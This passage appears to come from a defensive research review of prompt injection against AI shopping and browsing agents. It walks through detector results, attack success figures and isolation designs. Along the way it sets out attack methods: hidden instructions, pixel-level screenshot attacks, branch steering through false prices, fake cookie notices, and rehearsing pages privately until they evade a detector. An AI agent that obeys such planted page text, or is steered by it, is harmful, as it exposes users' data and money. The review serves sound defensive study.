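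Guardio, LayerX and Zenity sell security products, and Trail of Bits sells security reviews, so all four benefit from public concern. That is a reason to doubt their choice of examples and dramatic wording more than the events they describe. Zenity called Atlas the best protected of the browsers it had tested, so it didn't build its case on the weakest product. Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) lists Zenity's browser research as the winner of an AI security award. The award supports the quality of the technical work, but it is little evidence of how often the attacks would succeed against ordinary users.

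The basic weakness is also more than a sales claim, since Nolan (2025) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI itself expected some attacks on AI browsers to persist, despite its strong commercial interest in reassuring users.

### Whether anyone has been harmed

None of these reports identifies an ordinary user who lost money, data or an account because a hostile site misled their web agent. The researchers made most of the hostile pages themselves, though Guardio also tested Comet on a live phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. Several reports describe using test accounts or harmless files. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

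The number of entries in the OECD's incident database is not a count of victims, because the database includes proofs of concept and flaws with no reported harm. The AI-generated explanation in *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) treats the WhatsApp messages as harm to users, although it also describes the attack as a proof of concept. By contrast, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes an earlier flaw as a hazard, because the news report it drew on mentioned no harm.

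Second-hand summaries can also make unconfirmed attacks look successful. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News 2026 03 09* (2026) mentions a real-world bypass of an AI system for reviewing adverts. This appears to refer to the "military glasses" page that Palo Alto Networks reported, which had no confirmed success.

A real victim might also be hard to find. If Comet gave a card number to a fake Walmart, the bank would see an ordinary payment with correct details from the customer's own browser. The customer would probably report card fraud, and nothing on the statement would show that an agent typed the number. Few people use AI browsers, which may also help explain the lack of cases. Gulf News describes adoption as modest, partly because the agents are slow, and Futurism mentions one that took ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon basket.

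## Tests of detectors and of models trained to resist

Developers can try to stop attacks like those on Comet and Atlas when the agent reads the page, by warning the model in its prompt, running a separate detector over each page, or training the model to ignore planted instructions. These measures don't limit what the agent can do, so they protect the user only if the model or the detector recognises the attack.

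### Warnings in the prompt

Xu and colleagues tested three simple prompt defences on SeeAct running on Gemini 1.5. The first puts the user's request between two random strings of characters to help the model distinguish it from hostile text. The second warns the agent that it may meet injected instructions. The third, the "sandwich" defence, puts the request between two similar prompts that remind the model of its real task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for each field.

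| Field | No defence | Warning | Random strings | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 99.2 | 57.2 | 61.6 | 65.6 |
| Medicine | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 93.6 |
| Housing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cooking | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mean | 99.8 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

Almost all of the improvement came from finance. In housing and cooking, every attack still worked. The finance texts had also failed most often when the researchers moved them on the page or reused them on another model, so they may have been more fragile. Xu and colleagues appear to have used attack texts developed against the undefended agent. An operator who developed new texts against the warning could probably regain some of the lost success rate.

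A warning worked much better in *ScamWorld*, where one sentence about possible scams cut deception by 24 percentage points. The models there were newer, and every site displayed some sign of the fraud. Warnings seem to help when a model could recognise the problem but isn't looking for it, and to help less against text that an attacker has already tuned to the model's responses. They made no difference in the experiments on the check-to-action gap, where the page changed after the model had read it.

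Because warnings take little effort to add, companies use them alongside other measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft combines hardened system prompts, a separate product called Prompt Shields, and "spotlighting", a technique for isolating untrusted text.

### How detectors examine a page

A detector labels a piece of text or a screenshot as hostile or harmless before the agent acts on it. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues tested six detectors for text and six for images.

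Some text detectors use a language model. PromptArmor has GPT-4o judge whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. Known-answer detection tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key doesn't appear in the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text. DataSentinel builds on the same idea, but was also trained against a simulated attacker that learns to evade it.

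Other text detectors learn from labelled examples. Meta's PromptGuard is a small language model trained to classify text as an attack or not. An embedding classifier converts each passage into a list of numbers and learns which lists are typical of attacks.

Most of the image detectors work like the text detectors but examine a picture. JailGuard instead makes several altered copies of an image, has a model describe each one, and treats inconsistent descriptions as a sign of an attack.

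Du and colleagues wanted a faster detector for agents that use screenshots. Their system, SnapGuard, combines a measure of visual texture with a search for suspicious wording. For the texture, it calculates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. If g is the size of that change, the score is the variance of g over the whole screenshot:

> score = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

Ordinary pages have a high variance because they mix photographs, text and empty space. Du and colleagues found that hostile content tends to lower it. Two harmless examples had variances of about 17,000, while two hostile ones had variances of 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard flags anything below 4,450, a threshold chosen to limit false alarms from this test to 5%.

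SnapGuard checks the wording by extracting text from the screenshot and from a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which exposes faint text. It then searches for certain types of phrases, such as requests for passwords and invitations to follow a link.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

The table shows the percentage of each kind of material that the detectors flagged. The combined detector flags a passage if any of the individual text detectors does. A dash means the study did not include that test.

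| Material | PromptArmor (text) | Text detectors combined | GPT-4o (screenshots) | SnapGuard (screenshots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EIA*'s decoy fields, with an explicit instruction | 91.9 | 100.0 | 77.6 | 80 |
| *EIA*'s decoy fields, without one | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Owner-made pop-ups | 0.9 | 1.4 | 75.5 | 70 |
| *WebInject*'s pixel changes | – | – | 0.0 | 53 |
| *WASP*'s posts and issue reports | 60.7 | 60.7 | 92.9 | 71 |
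| Harmless material (false alarms) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 14 |

The text detectors depend heavily on explicit instructions. They found nearly all of the *EIA* passages that contained one and none of the 186 that didn't. They also missed almost all of the pop-ups, which contain instructions but surround them with other text. GPT-4o found three-quarters of the same pop-ups in screenshots, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the visible change a pop-up makes to the page. Across all 991 hostile passages in the benchmark, PromptArmor caught 28% and the combined detector 31%.

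Training a detector on web attacks helped only against the attack in the training data. An embedding classifier trained on some of *WASP*'s texts caught 90% of the remaining *WASP* texts but none from any other attack.

SnapGuard caught about half of the pixel attacks, all of which GPT-4o missed. Averaged over eight attacks, it detected 66% of hostile images, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. It was also faster, at 1.8 seconds per image instead of 14.5. For a kettle order with ten pages, that is the difference between 18 seconds of checking and nearly two and a half minutes. But SnapGuard wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. (Du and colleagues' headline rate of 9% averages this with a lower rate for single pictures.)

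Liu and colleagues report an average detection rate of only 38% for GPT-4o. This is below 55% mostly because they count every image equally, and 500 of their 2,022 hostile images were *WebInject* screenshots. An average over attacks therefore depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and an operator would choose different ones.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote *WASP*'s attack texts by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the aim, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. They didn't report whether agents still obeyed the milder texts, so the rewriting may have weakened the attack as well. But milder wording can help an attacker, as it did against Operator in *Mind the Web*.

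### When few pages are hostile

The text detectors' false-alarm rates apply to single passages, but one flagged passage is enough to stop the agent from using a page. The forum and software pages in *WAInjectBench* had 6.7 passages on average, and the combined detector wrongly flagged 2.48% of these passages. If the errors are independent, Liu and colleagues calculate, the share of harmless pages with at least one false alarm is

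> 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%

Even a rate of 1% per page would be high, because so few pages are hostile. Let b be the share of pages that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

> b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

Suppose agents read a million pages, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 90 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

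| Detector | Hostile pages caught | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example (90% detection, 1% false alarms) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o on screenshots (38%, 0.28%) | 38 | 2,800 | 1.3% |
| SnapGuard on screenshots (66%, 14%) | 66 | 139,986 | 0.05% |
| A detector whose alarms are half genuine (90%, 0.009%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The figure of 100 hostile pages is invented. For comparison, Khodayari and colleagues found explicit injections on about eight pages per million, though their survey could not detect every kind of attack.

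These experiments are too small to show that a detector reaches the last row's false-alarm rate. *WAInjectBench* has 722 harmless screenshots, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. Confirming a rate below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless pages with no false alarms. SnapGuard's overall score of 0.75 is also hard to apply to real browsing because it is an F1 score, which depends on the proportion of hostile samples, and about 70% of the samples in that test were hostile.

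Liu and colleagues found that requiring a majority of detectors to agree reduced the false-alarm rate to zero in their data, but also reduced the detection rate from 31% to 6% for text and from 50% to 1% for images.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, it would raise a false alarm in about 10% of orders that take ten pages at honest shops. If the agent asks the user to check each alarm and the user keeps finding nothing wrong, the user may start approving without looking. If the agent refuses to continue, honest shops lose sales and will ask the developer for an exemption. An exempt shop could then make a hostile change to its pages without setting off the detector.

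### Training on simulated attacks

A developer can also train the agent's own model to complete its task despite an attack. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates training material for this. Its agents use software functions instead of web pages, but the method shows how such training works.

A language model first writes a small working program, such as a simulated business system, with data that the agent can read and change. Another model invents a user's task. An attacker model then looks for text fields that an outsider could edit and that the agent will read during the task, and plants an instruction in one of them. After each run, automatic checks examine the final state of the program to determine whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's, or both. The training reward is the difference:

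> reward = completion of the user's task − completion of the attacker's task

If each part counts as 0 or 1, an agent scores 1 for completing only the user's task and −1 for completing only the attacker's. It scores 0 for refusing to do anything, so the model can't earn the full reward by refusing every task. It also scores 0 for completing both tasks, so in the kettle example, ordering the right kettle and leaking the user's address would earn no more than doing nothing.

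After this training, the ASR of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 36.1% to 18.1% on simulated systems that were not in its training data. The model also completed 75.9% of the users' tasks, up from 67.6%. On an independent benchmark, AgentDojo, its ASR fell from 29.2% to 18.3%. A smaller model's ASR on the simulated systems fell only from 25.1% to 22.8%.

Mou and colleagues used six fixed styles of attack and did not search for new ones. When they tested larger models that had not received this training, the results depended heavily on the style. GPT-5 obeyed 1.2% of attacks in a style common in earlier research but 59.1% of those in another style. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates ranged from 3.5% to 63.2%. A model that resists familiar attacks may still obey a new one written by a site operator, as Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion would suggest.

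Attacks also worked better when the agent encountered them early in the task and when they appeared near the end of the text it received. A shop's owner decides the order of the pages and where everything appears on them, while a commenter has little control over timing or position.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment of thousands of simulated websites for Chrome's browsing agent. The agent goes to a site's real address, and a program intercepts the request and returns a simulated page. Google avoids obvious test addresses because signs of a test may make a model behave differently than it would on the real web.

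### What the developers report

Developers publish more injection figures than they used to, but they run different tests. VentureBeat compared several developers' safety documents from 2026. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use, including browsing. OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks arriving through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published no injection score for its Gemini 3 models.

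The table lists later figures and some earlier ones. An attempt is one try at getting the model to obey, and safeguards are protections outside the model, such as detectors.

| Model | Test | Attempts or scale | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
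| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 and 200 attempts | 17.8% and 78.6%, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, without safeguards | 129 environments | 31.5% with extended thinking, 17.8% without |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, without safeguards | Same test as Opus 4.8 | 3.70% with extended thinking, 4.30% without |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks from Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
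| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Share of attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Robustness score of 97.13% | 2.87% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's test of its Chrome extension, in which the attacker adapts only by trying and combining techniques already known to work. The extension's original safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The comparison doesn't cover how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate tasks.

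The system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety document Anthropic published in July 2026, reports the largest improvement. Without safeguards, Opus 5 obeyed malicious instructions at about an eighth of Opus 4.8's rate when both used extended thinking. Sonnet 5 did better still, at 0.93%, while the more powerful Mythos 5 obeyed 29.7% of the time. More capable models evidently aren't always more resistant, so users who switch to one can lose protection.

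The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, apparently with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. This is a very good result, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The article also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI now tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. It failed about 75 times as often against indirect attacks, which place instructions in webpages, emails and other outside material. Cross (2026), in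 *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a similar gap for the newer model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but scored 97.13% against indirect ones.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its safety rules, usually by the user, so this claim isn't evidence that the model resists malicious websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

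Outside testers still report successful attacks. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the detector, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on frontier models from every provider. The tests cover office tasks rather than shopping, and the company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

### An operator who can rehearse

A single-attempt ASR applies to an attacker who writes one text and uses it without testing it. A shop owner can subscribe to the agent, try a hundred versions on a private copy of the shop, and publish only one that worked. The success rate after many attempts is therefore more relevant for such an operator.

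The results for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how much rehearsal could add. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

> 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, presumably because the model resists in some situations whatever the wording. Repetition still helps the attacker a great deal. The figures for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from the document show the same pattern. On a graphical interface, the rate rose from 17.8% to 78.6% over 200 attempts, but in a restricted coding environment it stayed at zero.

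An operator may therefore find no working text for some combinations of agent and task. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts suggests that such cases are becoming more common, although an operator with weeks to prepare could make many more attempts. Text that works once may also fail on some later visits, since a model doesn't always respond to the same page in the same way.

Rehearsal is more damaging to a fixed detector. SnapGuard gives the same screenshot the same verdict every time, so its 66% means that it flags about two-thirds of hostile pages on every visit and never flags the others. An operator who can run the detector privately will publish a page that it misses. Du and colleagues have released their code, and anyone can download PromptGuard. The detectors inside commercial products are harder to study, but a subscriber can still see whether the agent stops.

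A rough calculation gives the size of the obstacle. If a model obeys 2.87% of texts and a detector misses 34% of them, and the two are independent, the operator needs on average

> 1 / (0.0287 × 0.34) ≈ 102

texts to find one that passes both. Without the detector, the average would be 35. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that the true number varies widely and that some searches never succeed. Still, Syros and colleagues' system adapted one attack in about 15 minutes without human help, so a hundred trials are within reach of a shop that expects to earn money from the edit for months.

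The developer can respond by retraining the model or replacing the detector, which may stop the operator's text from working on every user's agent at once. The operator will probably see in the server's records that agents no longer follow the text, and can test new text before the next update. The developer has less information than the operator, because a page that passes the detector raises no alarm and the user may never report it. Cloaking makes it even harder for the developer to collect examples for training.

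An operator can avoid this effort by deceiving the agent without giving it instructions. The text detectors rely on finding explicit instructions, and the developers' injection tests don't measure whether an agent believes a false original price on a sale item.

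## Agent designs that restrict what a hostile page can cause

Some designs assume that a hostile page will eventually get past the detector and fool the model, so they restrict what the agent can do afterwards. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, argues that the system's structure should enforce these limits because instructions in the prompt are not enough.

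### Limiting the sites an agent can use

An agent that is buying a kettle has no reason to open the user's email, so its harness can block the email site for that task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's version. For each task, Chrome's design has one list of sites that the agent can only read and another of sites where it can also click and type. When the agent wants to use a new site, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This component never receives page content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.

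The model doesn't receive frames from unlisted sites. Chrome also checks any web address the model generates and allows only known, public ones, because a made-up address could carry the user's private data to an attacker.

If this works as designed, the model receives data only from listed sites and can pass it only to the sites where it may type. The protection depends on the component adding the right sites. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act, not the ones it may read, which may be why Gemini in Chrome could still read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026.

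A list of permitted sites doesn't restrict what the agent does on those sites. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested this in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), using attacks from the *WASP* benchmark and COBRA, a system that can limit an agent to certain sites or to certain operations on each site. With only a list of sites, COBRA blocked the five attacks that involved another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on a software project, and the attacker wrote text telling the agent to add an access key.

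COBRA blocked all 19 attacks once it also had a sitemap describing each operation on the site and the network request that triggers it. Two further attacks depended on the wording of an otherwise permitted comment, which these rules can't check.

The sitemaps came from *ceLLMate* (2025), which checks the browser's network requests instead of its clicks because a click has no fixed meaning. The website's developers supply the sitemap, which describes the site's operations. This makes sense when the attacker is someone commenting on the site, but a dishonest shop could describe its own operations falsely.

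### Writing the plan before reading any page

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planner model receives the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent opens a page. For the kettle order, the program might be:

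> find the named kettle in the shop
>
> read its price
>
> if the price is at most $40, put one in the basket and pay; otherwise, stop and tell the user

Ordinary software then runs the program. When a step needs information from a page, a second, quarantined model reads the page and returns a value, such as the price. This model can't change the program. If the kettle page contains an instruction to open the user's email, the planner never receives it, and the program has no step for opening email.

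This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. The page can't add an action or change the conditions for one, as long as the planner receives only trusted text and the software runs the program correctly. But the page still supplies the values, so if it falsely shows a $48 kettle at $32, the program takes the branch that buys it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

On a computer screen, the planner must prepare for many situations it can't observe, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in an earlier test environment with simple, named tools.

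Prepared routines are also predictable, which attackers can exploit. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for dismissing such notices. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack in one type of advert but not another. A shop's owner could carry out this attack without an advert and make the code match the screenshot.

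*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes a Python program instead of having a model choose where to click. The program calls named functions, such as "search products", that the researchers prepared by hand for each test site. In 616 of 627 runs, no model read any website content while the program was running.

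No *WASP* attack diverted Baya in 84 attempts with each of three models. The ordinary agents' average attack success rates were 16.2% and 25.5%, but these count every time agents started pursuing the attacker's goal, whether or not they achieved it. They achieved it at most 5.6% of the time in any one test, so Baya reduced completed attacks by much less than those averages suggest.

### Tracking where each value came from

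Branch steering works because a fixed plan still accepts false or hostile values. The original CaMeL therefore also has rules about where data may go. For example, a rule could let the user's address go to the shop but not to an advertiser. Foerster and colleagues left these rules out because the same click might open a harmless tab or confirm a payment.

COBRA applies such rules to network requests. After the planner writes the program, it adds the permitted sites, operations and values for each branch. In the kettle order, it could require the product field to match the named kettle and the quantity to be one. A separate program checks every outgoing request against these rules. COBRA also considers where a value came from, so it can accept an account number from the user but reject the same number if only a web page supplied it. If no trusted source can supply a critical value, COBRA asks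 the user for it before the task begins.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 199 attack cases of their own, and none succeeded. When they switched off the component that each attack targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded. Of the cases that other agents could also run, 94.4% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with only a fixed plan. The researchers designed these attacks to test particular components, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would encounter a successful attack on the web. But the results show that a fixed plan alone gives little protection against an attacker who supplies false values.

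The rules cover only what is visible in a request. In 13 cases from another benchmark, the agent made the same tool call whether the server was honest or hostile, and only the hidden effect on the server differed, so COBRA couldn't tell the two apart. The same problem arises when a shop receives a correct order but overcharges the card.

### A checker that does not read the page

In Chrome, the main model reads the page and proposes actions, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before the browser performs it. The critic receives information about the action, but not the unfiltered page, and decides whether the action serves the user's request. If the critic rejects the action, the main model has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

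The critic could stop the attack by Xu and colleagues in which an agent typed "NVIDIA" instead of "Microsoft", because the mismatch is visible in the action even though the hostile text that caused it is not. A click on "Buy" is harder to judge. Unless the critic also receives the total, the click looks the same whether the kettle costs $32 or $48.

Unlike a fixed plan, the critic offers no strict guarantee, because it is a model whose judgement can be wrong. Parker argues that a web page can't poison it directly, but a description of an action might still contain words the shop chose, such as a product name. It is unclear how much of that text reaches the critic.

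*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google article for business customers, claims that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Neither of Google's accounts gives an attack success rate or the number of legitimate tasks the critic interrupts.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table compares restricted agents with ordinary ones, using the same model within each row. For Baya, the average covers three models, and the ordinary agent had a browser in addition to the same website functions.

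| Design and model | Tasks | Ordinary agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for computer use, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one attempt | 109 desktop tasks | All, apparently by selection | 28.4% |
| The same, up to five attempts | 109 desktop tasks | All, apparently by selection | 56.9% |
| COBRA, Sonnet 5, up to five attempts | 361 desktop tasks | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| COBRA, Kimi K2.5, up to five attempts | 361 desktop tasks | 42.1% | 25.5% |
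| Baya, average | 581 website tasks | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Baya, GPT-5.6 Luna | 171 tasks on a shop site | 69.0% | 62.0% |

Foerster and colleagues report in their abstract that the protected agent retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure counts a task as a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A shopper can't place five orders and keep only the correct one, so 28% is the better guide for a purchase. However, the comparison probably overstates the loss, because the 109 tasks appear to be the ones Claude had completed without protection, and it might not complete all of them again.

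COBRA's headline figure, that it retains 97% of completed tasks, is relative to an agent that already has a fixed plan. With Sonnet 5, COBRA completed about a quarter fewer tasks than an ordinary agent.

Baya completed more tasks than the ordinary agents, but much of its lead came from a forum site. If the forum is left out, the totals for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are:

> Gemini: Baya 364 of 475 (77%), ordinary agent 366 of 475 (77%)
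>
> GPT-5.6 Luna: Baya 335 of 475 (71%), ordinary agent 363 of 475 (76%)

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a large advantage. One reason is that a single button can replace a long series of function calls. To reorder an item, an ordinary agent can click "Reorder", while Baya has to identify the customer and the item, create a basket, enter the delivery and billing details, and submit the order.

Baya took an average of 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the ordinary agent with the same functions. These figures exclude the work of preparing each website. That work might be worthwhile for a large retailer, but few developers would do it for a small shop. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that generates sitemaps automatically, and its unedited maps included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 website tasks.

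### Designs that trust the site's owner

Chow and colleagues assume that website operators are honest and that their servers work as intended. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) defend this assumption in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, arguing that owners have "little incentive to launch attacks against their own users" because their reputation would suffer. The earlier break-even calculation supports their argument for a large retailer, but not for a throwaway shop or a contractor.

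Piet and colleagues distinguish hijacking, where an attacker makes the agent do something outside the task, from outcome manipulation, where the agent does the task but gets a worse result. Fixed plans prevent hijacking. A dishonest shop can make money from outcome manipulation, which Chow and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope.

The distinction also affects the finding by Piet and colleagues that 81% of 860 benchmark tasks need no model while the program is running. They class these tasks as safe, assuming that every site has a complete set of trusted functions. One of their examples is adding the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a basket, which a program can do by comparing prices and ratings. No injected text can hijack that program, but the shop's owner can still control which headphones it picks by inventing the ratings.

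A dishonest owner could also weaken the separation between planning and reading. When one of Baya's programs fails, the planner receives the error message and writes a new version. Chow and colleagues require that these messages contain no website content or other text an attacker could control. On a hostile site, the owner's server may write the message, so it could include an instruction to the planner. Even if the planner followed that instruction, the new program could call only the functions prepared in advance. Chow and colleagues don't test this case because it breaks their assumption about the owner.

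WebMCP-Phalanx has a similar limit. Lee and colleagues label each tool by its origin and behaviour, and tools with the highest label go directly to the model that can act. The browser downgrades a tool that is declared read-only but sends data elsewhere. But a dishonest shop's checkout tool could have a valid origin and behave exactly as declared while the shop sells a kettle that doesn't match its description.

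COBRA offers some protection against edits made during maintenance. It stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each sitemap or tool description that the user approves, and any change to the description requires new approval, so a developer can't add an operation to the approved list unnoticed. The fingerprint doesn't cover the server, so the developer could leave the description alone and change what the server does when an order arrives.

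### The kettle order with all the restrictions

Suppose all of these restrictions apply to the agent and the kettle shop is hostile. The harness lets the agent act only on the shop's site and its payment provider's. The shop adds an instruction to its page telling the agent to open the user's email, but the plan has no such step and the harness blocks the email site. The shop can't reach the user's other accounts through the agent unless one of these restrictions fails.

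The shop still receives everything the purchase needs, such as the user's name, address and payment. A data rule can keep the agent from filling in an unnecessary date of birth, but it can't withhold the delivery address. The agent also bases its decision on the price, product name, description and stock level that the shop supplies. Unless the plan includes a comparison with another source, blocking every other site leaves the agent entirely dependent on what the shop says about the kettle.

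The restrictions can still make an attack less profitable. Using the invented figures from the earlier calculation, if isolation cuts off data from other accounts and reduces the shop's gain per success from $50 to $5, the success rate needed to break even rises from 0.4% to 4%. The shop would still profit if more than 4% of agents accepted a misleading offer.

### Comparing the order with the request

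Before paying, the harness can compare the order with the user's original request. For the kettle, the rule would be:

> pay only if the basket contains one named kettle and nothing else, the total is at most $40, and the payee is the chosen shop

Ordinary code can apply this rule without relying on the model to judge whether the order seems reasonable. The table shows what the rule would catch, based on reasoning from the rule rather than on an experiment.

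| What the shop does | Does the comparison catch it? |
|---|---|
| Puts a different kettle in the basket | Yes, if the checkout names it correctly |
| Adds a $6 warranty to the $32 kettle | Yes, from the item list, though the $38 total is within the limit |
| Raises the total to $48 | Yes |
| Raises the price from $32 to $39 | No |
| Directs the payment to another company | Yes, if the payee's name comes from a source the shop doesn't control |
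| Adds an employee's referral code | No |
| Describes a used kettle as new | No |
| Displays $32 and charges $48 | No, because the displayed order is correct |

The rule checks whether the order shown at checkout satisfies the user's request. It can't check whether the shop will charge and deliver what that order states, so a dishonest shop can display an order that satisfies the request and then charge or deliver something else.

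A false description can pass even if every item in the basket is correct. If the user asked for a kettle that holds 1.7 litres and the page gives that capacity for a one-litre model, the agent will find no mismatch. It could look up the model number on the manufacturer's site, but only if it can access that site and its plan includes the lookup. For a shop's own brand, there may be no independent source.

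If the user asks for something vague, such as "a good kettle", the code can check only the payee and perhaps a price limit. The payee check can also cause false alarms, because a shop's legal name may differ from the name on its website.

### Reading the page again before payment

The comparison is only useful if it applies to the order the user is about to place. In the check-to-action experiments, agents acted on prices that had changed since they read the page. The harness should reload the final checkout page after the agent enters the address and delivery option, since either can change the total. It should read the items, total and payee from that version, apply the rule, and pay at once if the order passes. Any later change should cancel the payment and restart the check.

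In a plan-first design, the planner can write this step in advance. The quarantined model would only have to return the total as a number, and the code would compare it with $40. A hostile page could still cause that model to return the wrong number, but it couldn't make the code accept a returned total of $48. The evaluations of Baya and COBRA don't measure how many bad orders such a step would stop, or how often harmless page changes would interrupt a purchase.

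Neither a second reading nor the pre-click check by Jiang and colleagues can detect a price that changes only on the server. Zingrillo and colleagues also point out that a checkout request may contain only the item's identifier and not the total on the screen. COBRA then has no amount to check in the request and has to rely on a model reading the screen, where an advert or review could imitate the real price. On a hostile shop's page, the owner also chooses what total to display.

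## Page records, payment limits and legal deterrence

A dishonest shop can display any total it likes, but it takes a bigger risk if someone can later prove what it displayed, take the money back or fine it. Records, payment controls and laws change what the operator can expect to gain or lose, but they don't make the agent harder to fool.

### Comparing a page with its earlier versions

The simplest record is a saved copy of the page. If the agent's harness saves the kettle page at each visit, it can compare today's copy with last week's and list the differences. This could expose problems that a single copy would not, such as a claim that the kettle "was $64" when every earlier copy shows $32. It would also show when a hidden sentence or a new form field first appeared.

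Prices, stock levels, reviews and adverts change constantly on honest shops' pages, though. If a shop edits 4% of its 5,000 product pages each day, a tool that reports every difference would raise 200 alerts daily, and a reviewer could easily miss the one that matters. The tool could instead report only new form fields, new script sources, a new payee and text hidden from people. That would cut the alerts sharply, but the operator could then put the hostile sentence in the visible product description, which the tool ignores.

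A saved copy is also weak proof in a dispute. The encrypted connection lets the browser verify that a page came from the shop, but it leaves no signature that the user could later show to a bank, so the shop can say that the user altered the copy.

### Comparing what different visitors receive

An agent's developer could pool the copies of a page that many users' agents receive. If 1,000 agents open the kettle page in a day and 20 of them get a sentence that the others don't, those 20 copies stand out. The shop can't avoid this by recognising an auditor, because the copies come from its intended victims. But if the shop sends the same hostile page to every agent, all the copies match, and the developer would need copies from people's ordinary browsers for comparison.

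Honest shops also show visitors different pages, because delivery costs depend on the address and many shops test two layouts at once. Pages may contain names and past orders, so pooling users' full pages would expose private data. Agents could instead share a few facts, such as the item, seller and price. This would reveal a shop that charges one user $39 and everyone else $32, although an honest discount code could produce the same pattern.

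### Signed and publicly logged code

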